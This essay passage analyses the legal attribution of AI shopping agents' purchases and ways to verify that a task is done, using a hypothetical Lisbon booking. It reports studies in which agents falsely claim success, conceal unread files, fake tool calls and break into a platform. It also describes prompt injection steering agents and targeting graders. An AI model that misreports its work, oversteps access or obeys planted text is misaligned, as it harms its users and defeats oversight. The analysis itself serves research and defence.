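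The rule fits AI agents badly because it covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". If Ana's agent orders eleven tickets, her own software made the error. A court might interpret the wording broadly enough to cover her, but otherwise she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely releases one party from a contract because of a mistake that the other had no reason to notice.

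A different part of section 10 could help Ana more. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a transmission error that the other would have caught by following it. If Ana's side signs an order for €380, somebody changes it to €830 on the way, and the agency skips the agreed signature check, Ana could refuse the altered order.

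The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 with AI and other newer systems in mind. It recognises contracts that automated systems form or perform. It attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under this wording, that person is more likely to be Ana, who wants the trip, than the company that runs the software for her.

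Under the Model Law, a counterparty also may not rely on an automated action if the person it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew or should have known this. For example, an airline would have trouble enforcing an order for forty seats from an agent that had only ever bought one. An order for a €450 ticket would probably not be unusual enough for the rule to apply. Like other UNCITRAL model laws, the Model Law has no force in a country until that country enacts it, and legislators can change the text when they do.

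It is harder to decide what a counterparty knew when it also used an automated system. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which reached Singapore's highest court, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell Ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. They found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so they upheld the contracts. This test suits a program that follows fixed rules. But nobody who trained a language model had Ana's trip in mind, so a court would need another test, such as whether a reasonable person looking at the order would have noticed something wrong.

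### When a company's chatbot gets its own rules wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the seller's software made the mistake. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the actual rule, which allowed no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

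The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on.

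The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent in law. But the result is hard to fault, because Air Canada chose the chatbot, could correct it and benefited from it. If the booking agency's AI agent described a voucher-only fare as refundable, Ana would have a similar argument.

Ana might still have trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on the summary. Moffatt was a grieving customer who had no reason to compare web pages. Ana's agent can read the full fare rules in a second, and a seller may argue that it should have done so before trusting a summary. If courts accept that argument, customers who use agents would have less protection than those who shop for themselves.

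### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's case against Perplexity is about access to a website, not payment for a purchase, but the judges still had to decide whose act the access was before they could decide whether it was lawful. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, to agents like Perplexity's.

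#### The complaint and the injunction

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Browsers send websites a short label called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025), Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got round it within 24 hours.

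Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon's central accusation was that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

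On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. Judge Chesney applied the same reasoning to Perplexity's Comet browser. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected there. She gave Perplexity seven days to seek help from the appeals court (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*), which soon suspended the order (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can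 stay on Amazon*, 2026).

#### Why the appeals court lifted it

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning at length.

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The assistant is neither.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
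3. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.
4. The user therefore enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.
5. Perplexity probably did not enter them, so Amazon's claim was likely to fail whether or not Perplexity had permission.

*Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had considered only whether it had permission. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

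The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They warned that Amazon's reading might make customers who used the assistant guilty of aiding a crime. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade them. Amazon argued that the assistant might choose a worse product or price, but according to SCC Online, the court answered that customers would blame the assistant they had chosen.

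The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically right. But step 3 is fragile. Wu points out that ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, so its requests don't come from the customer's machine. If Ana gave the same order to both products, the one entering the shop's computers might be Ana with Comet but OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent.

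Wu would ask instead whose task the agent was carrying out. A provider whose agent carries out the customer's task would be presumed to share her right to enter, but would lose that right if it used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. A shop can't see the customer's instruction, but Wu replies that it can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest in litigation. This test is better than one based on a server's location, which has little to do with what Ana wanted. However, it doesn't clearly resolve cases where a planted instruction controls the agent, since the agent is then carrying out a stranger's task.

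#### What remains open

The judges left tort and contract claims open, and they also left room for a different result under the anti-hacking laws. Cooley notes that a company with more control over its agent, or with servers that contact the website directly, might count as the one gaining access. Shumaker, a law firm, likewise finds no universal rule in the opinion for attributing an agent's acts. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a customer owes the price of whatever her agent buys, although the idea that she acts through a tool suggests that she would.

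A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate its users through its terms of service. This is awkward for customers, because if the customer is the one who enters the store, she also breaks any rule against bringing an agent. Amazon's terms allow it to close a customer's account for using the assistant, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had done so. Contract claims can also reach the company behind the software. Ropes & Gray note that LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction in a settlement after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

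On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents entering their systems (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and had just blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Both the complaint and the block rely on contract. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta maintains that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other retailers' websites.

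### Three ways the Lisbon trip could go wrong

The law that governs Ana's bookings depends on where she and the sellers are and on the sellers' terms. Under rules like those above, these are the likely results.

| What goes wrong | Does the booking bind Ana? | Who bears the loss at first? | What does a signed mandate change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €450 for a flight when she allowed €400 | Yes, unless the agency knew or should have known of the limit | Ana | It can move the loss to whoever saw the limit and ignored it |
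| The agent buys a fare that is refundable only as a voucher | Usually | Ana, unless the seller misdescribed the fare | It helps her only if it defines "refundable" |
| Planted text makes the agent book a different hotel | Not if the hotel planted the text; probably yes if the hotel is innocent | Ana, if the money has gone to a fraudster | It may count against her |

#### The agent exceeds the budget

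On the tool view, Ana ordered a €450 ticket. On the authority view, the agent had no actual authority to spend that much, so the result depends on what the agency saw. If the agent used her account and saved card, the agency had no warning of a limit, and the booking binds her under both views.

A mandate with a €400 ceiling changes this only for parties who see the ceiling. In AP2 the ceiling goes to Ana's wallet, and the agency may never learn of it. The wallet should refuse a payment above the ceiling. If it pays anyway, the agency has relied on a normal order in good faith, and Ana's complaint is against the wallet's operator. If the mandate showed the agency the ceiling, it would be much harder for the agency to claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

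Once Ana notices the purchase, she can keep the loss small by cancelling quickly, because the seat is refundable. If she knows the price and takes the flight, she has ratified the purchase.

If the flight cost €450 and the hotel €620, and each seller saw a mandate for up to €1,000, neither had reason to object. Ana would owe €1,070, because a limit on the total that she never told the sellers about cannot reduce what she owes them.

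#### The agent misreads "refundable"

Suppose the agent buys the €380 fare, and the airline gives passengers who cancel a voucher instead of cash. A human clerk might reasonably have understood "refundable" to include vouchers. In that case he had actual authority, and Ana bears the loss from her vague instruction. If his reading was unreasonable, the booking would probably still bind her, because the agency didn't know about the condition. The tool view gives the same result. European consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within fourteen days, but this right does not cover flights, or hotel rooms for specific dates.

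The result changes if the agency displayed the fare as "fully refundable". In that case the mistake began with the seller, and Ana has a misrepresentation claim like the one that succeeded in *Moffatt*.

A mandate could help either side. If it required a 90% cash refund and the agency accepted the mandate for a voucher fare, the agency could hardly say it didn't know about that condition. But under AP2 she would more likely have approved a list of fare codes, with no condition on refunds. If the voucher fare is on that list, the agency can produce her signature next to the fare's code, and she has agreed to the result of the agent's misreading.

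#### A planted instruction misleads the agent

The attacker's identity matters most here. If the hotel hid the text on its own page, it knows that the booking doesn't reflect Ana's wishes, so it can't reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make it. Ana could also cancel the contract for fraud. She would have to prove that the text was there, so a saved copy of the page would help her more than any signature on the order.

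If a stranger planted the review text that steers agents to a hotel, and the hotel did nothing wrong, Ana probably has to pay or accept the hotel's cancellation terms, because the hotel received a valid order within the limits. She could sue the stranger if she could find him.

In the worst case, the hotel is fraudulent and does not exist, and Ana has to recover the €580 it took. Under EU payment law, a bank must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, less up to €50 in some cases, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. But Ana signed a mandate allowing her agent to pay up to €600 for a hotel, so the bank can argue that she authorised this payment. Her claim would be stronger if she had signed nothing and her agent had been limited to comparing prices. She may do better to dispute the card charge on the grounds that the hotel never provided the room.

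If courts and banks treated a mandate as conclusive proof that the customer wanted a particular purchase, they would shift the losses from prompt injection onto customers, who are the least able to prevent them.

#### Claims against the agent's provider

A human clerk who ignored his instructions would have to compensate Ana for her loss. With an AI agent, her claim would be against the company that provides it, and would depend mainly on the company's terms, which may limit its liability as far as consumer law permits. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unwanted fare.

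Wu's question about whose errand the agent was running also helps here. If the provider had steered Ana to the €140 room because the hotel paid it a commission, it would have been serving itself, and she would have a strong case. If the agent just chose badly, the answer is less obvious. Still, leaving her with the whole loss would be odd when the provider can test its agents, correct them and spread the cost of their errors over millions of purchases.

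### Whether agents should have a legal status of their own

Some of these difficulties arise because an AI agent cannot own anything, owe anything or appear in court. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a registered company that humans own and AIs run, which could do all three. An airline that wasn't paid for an order could sue the company that placed it. The company could also promise that it had authority and pay if the promise was false, as a human agent must.

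Arbel and colleagues want the law to treat AIs as persons so that penalties fall on whatever makes the decisions. Their argument does not require AIs to be conscious. The law already treats ordinary companies as persons for practical reasons.

Jack Balkin, a legal scholar whom they cite as a leading opponent of their view, thinks the law should focus on allocating rights and duties among human beings. *Moffatt* supports his position, because Air Canada tried to distance itself from its own chatbot even without a statute to help it. If agents had a recognised legal status, companies could put their riskiest work into thinly funded entities and leave customers to claim against those entities instead. Arbel and colleagues would let courts reach the owners' assets when an entity has too little capital, but Ana would then have to make a second argument, about corporate finance, to recover the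 price of a flight.

Counterparties also have limited need for the new status because UETA and the Model Law already attribute an agent's order to a person or company that can own property and be sued. If that person or company is unlikely to be able to pay, legislators could require insurance, which would protect the airline without creating a new kind of legal person.

A larger objection is that the competition for resources that is supposed to give these companies coherent goals could also move money and influence away from humans. Arbel and colleagues list this risk, gradual disempowerment, among the objections they have to answer.

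Legislators have so far shown little interest in giving AI systems legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 it took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it.

The case for a separate legal status is strongest for agents that hold their own money and operate for months without close supervision, because it becomes less accurate to call an agent merely a tool as its owner becomes less involved. The case is weak for Ana's agent, because she asked for a particular trip, set a budget and will be travelling herself.

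## What counts as evidence that a task is complete

Ana's flight sub-agent reports that her flight to Lisbon is booked. She still has to find out whether she has a seat, however a court would treat the order.

### Four claims in one report

"Booked" could mean several things, and any of them can be true while another is false. It could mean that the sub-agent searched, filled in the form and sent the order. It could mean that the result meets the agreed conditions, so that Ana has a refundable economy seat on the right date for at most €400. It could mean that the seller has the money. Ana may also take it to mean that the seller is responsible for putting things right if there turns out to be no seat.

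| What happened | Were the steps run? | Is the result as agreed? | Did the seller get the money? | Who has to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline accepts the order, then loses it | Yes | No | No | The airline |
| The sub-agent buys a non-refundable seat | Yes | No | Yes | Usually Ana, as far as the seller is concerned |
| The seat is right, but the bank reverses the charge | Yes | Yes | No | Ana, who still owes the fare |
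| The sub-agent reports comparing ten airlines, compares two and buys a suitable seat | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the agent's provider |
| The agency takes the money and goes bankrupt before buying the ticket | Yes | No | Yes | The agency, which can't pay |

Evidence for one column is often useless for another. A bank statement shows that money moved, but not whether the fare is refundable. The last column also depends on contracts and law, so technical evidence can help but isn't enough to settle it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists task completion, payment and responsibility as separate things that people need to be able to enforce after agents have dealt with one another. The paper favours recording all three on blockchains, but acknowledges that a blockchain can't determine whether a model reasoned correctly or whether the information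 it retrieved is true.

### How often agents report success falsely

The easiest evidence to obtain is the agent's own claim that it completed the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such claims on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which software compares the final database with the one the task required. The study used 9,876 conversations by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the airline tasks, such as changing a flight, agents failed 393 times out of 1,797. In 45% of those failures, the agent closed by claiming to have done what the customer wanted, so about one airline conversation in ten ended with a false report of success.

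Across all tasks, agents reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, and its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Later models have the same problem in longer jobs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this generous measure, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the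 gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. However, the researchers made the scenarios demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents overclaim in easy work.

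Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each one with the record of the agent's work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

Of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that its change would create some missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had carried out its steps, and only its claim about the result was false. Resolving such a case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

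Agents also accept what a website sends them as true. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers interfered with the sites agents were using. Of the six agents that read pages as text, four declared the task complete in at least 99% of these runs, but between 54% and 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status.

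Agents controlling robots make similar errors. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compares three such agents' claims of success with an independent check. The best agent's claims were true 54 times out of 57, and the other two agents' claims were true 36 times out of 49 and 30 times out of 41. Some agents also succeed without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 simulated tasks but failed to report this in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. An AI agent that kept going in this way after booking a ticket might buy a second one.

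Training probably explains part of this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that when a grader can't tell whether a model finished a task or only appeared to, the model earns high marks for appearing to finish. OpenAI has blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

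### Checking the final state

Ana's agent platform can look up the booking at the airline and compare it with what she agreed to. Ordinary code can do this by evaluating a condition such as:

status = ticketed, and cabin = economy, and refundable = yes, and price ≤ €400

The lookup takes almost no effort and directly tests whether the result is as agreed. But it needs access to the airline's system, and the code should fetch the record itself. If the code relies on a page that the sub-agent saved, a forged success message would get past both the sub-agent and the code.

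Letting the user check the result may also discourage false claims. In the telecom tasks on tau2-bench, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone, agents falsely reported success in only 3% of their failures. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one set of tasks allowed such checks and it may have differed from the others in other ways.

The timing of a check also matters. An airline may hold a seat for a day while it waits for payment, so a reservation found on Monday could lapse by Tuesday. Checking for a ticket number instead of a reservation avoids that mistake. Another check shortly before the trip would reveal a later cancellation.

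A check of only the final state can miss a false report made along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips. In both, the agent tried to deliver them before it had permission, and the system refused. One agent then apologised, while the other falsely claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered them, and the automatic check gave both full marks because it tested only where the clips ended up. Similarly, a check that finds one correct flight ticket could miss a second one that the agent bought by accident under another booking number.

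The condition itself may also be wrong, for example if it leaves out the departure date. Even specialists write faulty checks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, recently reviewed four tests used to measure AI and found one sound and three flawed.

### Signed receipts

A receipt is a statement, signed by a party other than the agent, that an event took place. For the flight, the airline could sign the ticket number, fare conditions, price, time and a hash of the order. Ana's platform would verify the signature with the airline's public key, check that the hash matches the order it has on record, and compare the details with her conditions. AP2's payment and checkout receipts are of this kind.

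Signing a receipt and checking the signature take a tiny fraction of a second, so the main difficulty is getting sellers to issue receipts in a common format. The advantage over looking up the booking is that Ana can keep a receipt. If the airline later denies having sold her a refundable fare, she can show the airline's signature to her bank or a court.

A signed statement can still be false. The airline's database may contain an error, and the fraudulent hotel that takes €580 from Ana would sign a receipt for a room that doesn't exist. Who signs also matters. A receipt from the booking agency shows that the agency accepted Ana's order, but the agency may not yet have bought anything from the airline. A payment processor's receipt may show only that the processor approved the charge, which the bank could still reverse.

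Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the customer, after checking a piece of work, give the agent a signed receipt stating that this particular agent completed it to a given specification. The agent could collect these receipts as a record of its reliability. But it could build an impressive record by accepting only easy work, and a dishonest customer could damage a competitor's agent by reporting failures that never happened.

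### Repeating the work

If the task is a calculation, somebody can run it again and compare the answers. Two computers running the same ordinary program on the same input should produce identical output, so comparing hashes is enough. This is strong evidence about the calculation and doubles its cost. A customer who can't afford that can repeat a random sample. If she repeats a proportion *q* of the jobs and the agent has faked *m* of them, her chance of catching at least one fake is

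1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

A checker who repeats 5% of the jobs has about a 92% chance of catching an agent that faked fifty of them, but only a 5% chance if it faked one.

Language models make it harder to compare two runs of a task because the same request can produce different wording each time. A second agent could repeat the fare search, and Ana's platform could compare the cheapest fares the two agents found. But prices may have changed between the searches, and repeating the purchase would leave her with two tickets.

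Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which several agents do the same job and those that give the most common answer share a reward. This works best when the agents make different mistakes. If each of two agents is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if they use the same model and read the same page, both may be wrong nearly 10% of the time. For example, a second copy of the hotel sub-agent could accept the same false claim that the €90 room is closed.

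### Remote attestation

Some processors can run a program in protected memory designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or changing it. Before the program starts, the processor calculates a hash of it. When Ana's platform asks for evidence, the processor signs this hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer, and the platform compares the hash with that of the approved program. The signed response also includes a nonce, a number used only once, so that an old response can't be reused.

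This is evidence about the software that ran, so it bears on the claim that the agent carried out its steps. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using it to check that an agent's code is unmodified before giving the agent sensitive data. But an unmodified agent can still falsely report success, as the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests did.

Remote attestation is more useful for the ordinary code that records what an agent does. Smyth and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Evaluators found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. If a protected program outside the agent's control had made and signed the record, anyone relying on it would have more reason to believe that the recorded calls took place.

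*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, a 2024 benchmark, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 chips. The main weakness is that someone with physical access to a machine can attack it. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected systems based on Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such a key can sign false evidence. Ana's platform therefore has to trust whoever runs the data centre as well as the manufacturer, and a dishonest operator has the best opportunity to tamper with its own machines.

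### Zero-knowledge proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing all the data it used. Suppose the hotel sub-agent has a list of discounted rates that its contract with the hotels requires it to keep confidential. It could use such a proof to show that €270 is the lowest price on the list for Ana's dates without disclosing the others.

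1. The sub-agent publishes a commitment to the list. This works like a hash with random data mixed in, so nobody can guess the contents and the sub-agent can't change them later.
2. Software turns the rule "find the lowest price" into a large set of equations. Numbers that satisfy all of them exist only if the sub-agent applied the rule correctly.
3. The sub-agent uses its private list to produce a short proof that it knows such numbers.
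4. Ana's platform checks the proof against the equations, the commitment and the answer of €270.

In formal terms, the proof shows that the sub-agent knows some hidden data *w* for which

*F*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *F* is the program, *x* is the public input and *y* is the result. In a sound system, a sub-agent that applied the rule incorrectly has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

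The proof doesn't show that the list was accurate or complete. The sub-agent could have left out a €200 room before it made the commitment. If each hotel signed its own rate, the sub-agent couldn't invent prices, but Ana would still need a way to check that the list was complete.

Proving a simple calculation, such as that two hidden prices add up to no more than €1,000, takes a fraction of a second. Proving that a language model produced a particular output takes much longer. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving an agent's task that involves a hundred such runs would take about 25 hours. Newer provers may be faster, but the main obstacle for Ana is that a valid proof could show that a certain model wrote "your flight is booked" in response to certain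 text even if the flight did not exist.

### Proofs of what a website sent

Many airlines won't sign receipts for agents any time soon, though they already show customers a booking page. Ana's sub-agent could forward that page to her, but she would have no way to tell whether the sub-agent had made it up.

The secure connection to the airline's website, which uses TLS, lets the sub-agent confirm that it is talking to the airline, but it doesn't prove to her that the airline wrote the page. Once connected, both ends protect their messages with the same secret keys, so anyone with those keys, including the sub-agent, could have written it. TLSNotary, an open-source tool, solves this by involving a third computer, called a notary.

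1. The sub-agent and the notary set up the connection together. Each has only part of the secret keys, so the sub-agent can't forge a message from the airline.
2. The airline's site sends the booking page as usual and doesn't need to know about the notary.
3. The sub-agent commits to what it received, and the notary signs the commitment without seeing the page's contents.
4. The sub-agent shows Ana's platform the parts that matter, such as the ticket number and fare conditions, with proof that they match the commitment. It can keep her passport number hidden.

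The result is evidence that the airline's server sent this text in this session. Unlike a signed receipt, it requires no cooperation from the airline. But Ana has to trust the notary, because the sub-agent could forge the page if the notary shared its part of the keys. She can avoid this risk by having her own platform act as the notary.

The method uses a lot of data. For an upgrade planned for 2025, TLSNotary's developers estimated that the sub-agent would have to upload about 39 megabytes for a 1-kilobyte request with a 100-kilobyte reply. This is acceptable for confirming one flight but wasteful for comparing thousands of fares. The proof shows only what the page contained at the time. If the site displays "confirmed" before the airline has issued the ticket, the sub-agent can honestly prove that it received a misleading message.

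### Why code is easier to accept than research

All these methods need a condition that software can evaluate, and some tasks provide one more easily than others. Code and mathematical proofs rank high on what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, so a customer can accept either from an agent she doesn't know. For open-ended research, she needs an agent she already trusts or an expert who has time to examine the work.

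They propose dividing a task until somebody can check each part, and assigning it only then. For Ana, "arrange a good trip" would become a flight and a hotel, each with conditions, and a choice of neighbourhood that she makes herself. This doesn't work as well for research. A customer can check that every source exists and that the sums are correct, but still receive a report that addresses the wrong question. Code has a milder form of the same problem, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

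*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

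*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' work met 65% of the requirements in the previous round, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. To catch this mistake, a reviewer would have had to understand why the answers were missing, because checking that the experiment had run and that the numbers added up wouldn't have exposed it.

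### Human graders

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a standard closer to a customer's. Evaluators compare an AI's work on a real freelance project, such as a video or an architectural design, with what a paid professional delivered. They judged the best agent's work to be at least as good on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test first came out.

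People can recognise faults that nobody wrote down in advance, but they are slow and inconsistent. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight reports in an AI safety competition, with a suggested 20 to 30 minutes for each. Schipper read seven in one evening, and a script later showed that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a customer who relies on human graders should have them mark some of the work twice.

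### Models as graders

A model can grade work in seconds, but it may mistake a confident report for evidence that the task is complete. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether agents on tau2-bench had completed their tasks. No model scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the models the full task specification didn't improve their scores. They treated confident language at the end of a conversation as a sign of success, regardless of what had happened in the database.

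A simple program that counts words and phrases did better, at about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for a person to review, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best model caught 13%. But half of the program's alarms were false, and it needed retraining for each kind of work. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the program and the models in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

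Newer models can grade much better when they are given the record of the agent's work and told which kinds of false claims to look for. Yang and colleagues built a checker this way using GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93.06% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. This is consistent with Advani's result, because the models were newer and the question was easier. Their checker compares a report with a record, whereas Advani's graders had to work out whether a task had succeeded. A report can match the record and still be wrong if the record contains a forged success message.

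Graders can also favour work for the wrong reasons. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased. In Epoch's November trial, models preferred their own work to better work by people. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories by models of the same family. The character the grader had been trained to have made a bigger difference, changing the scores it gave to identical stories. Using a different company's model as the grader may therefore reduce favouritism without making the scores reliable.

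Tomašev and colleagues warn that a dishonest agent could also attack the grader by planting a prompt injection in the work it submits. If the grader's approval releases a payment, the agent has a strong reason to try. Ana's platform is safer if ordinary code checks the price, date and ticket number, and a model only comments on matters such as whether the hotel's reviews look genuine.

### When one agent vouches for another

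Suppose the hotel sub-agent, B, gives part of its search to a cheaper helper, C. B then reports to Ana's agent, A, that C compared fifty hotels and reserved the best one. A has never dealt with C and may have no way to contact it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed summary of how C performed. When the work is finished, A checks B's own work, then checks the signed statements from C to confirm that B verified C's part. If something goes wrong, A claims against B under their agreement, and B claims against C under theirs. In the Lisbon trip, the people or companies behind the agents would handle these claims.

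For A to rely on B's word about C, all of the following have to be true:

- B signed the statement, and it concerns this task.
- B examined C's work and did not merely repeat C's report.
- B's examination was capable of revealing a failure.
- B would have told A about a failure if it had found one.

A digital signature with a task number and date addresses only the first point. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, which would help with the third. Certification is weaker evidence on the second point, because an agent with a good checking procedure can still skip it. Making B liable for C's mistakes gives B a reason to check carefully, but also a reason to conceal any mistake that A is unlikely to discover.

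Current agents often fail on the second point. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. They ran 1,200 further file reviews with six models, requiring sub-agents in some and prohibiting them in others. Agents covered more files when they were required to use sub-agents. But when a review with sub-agents was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

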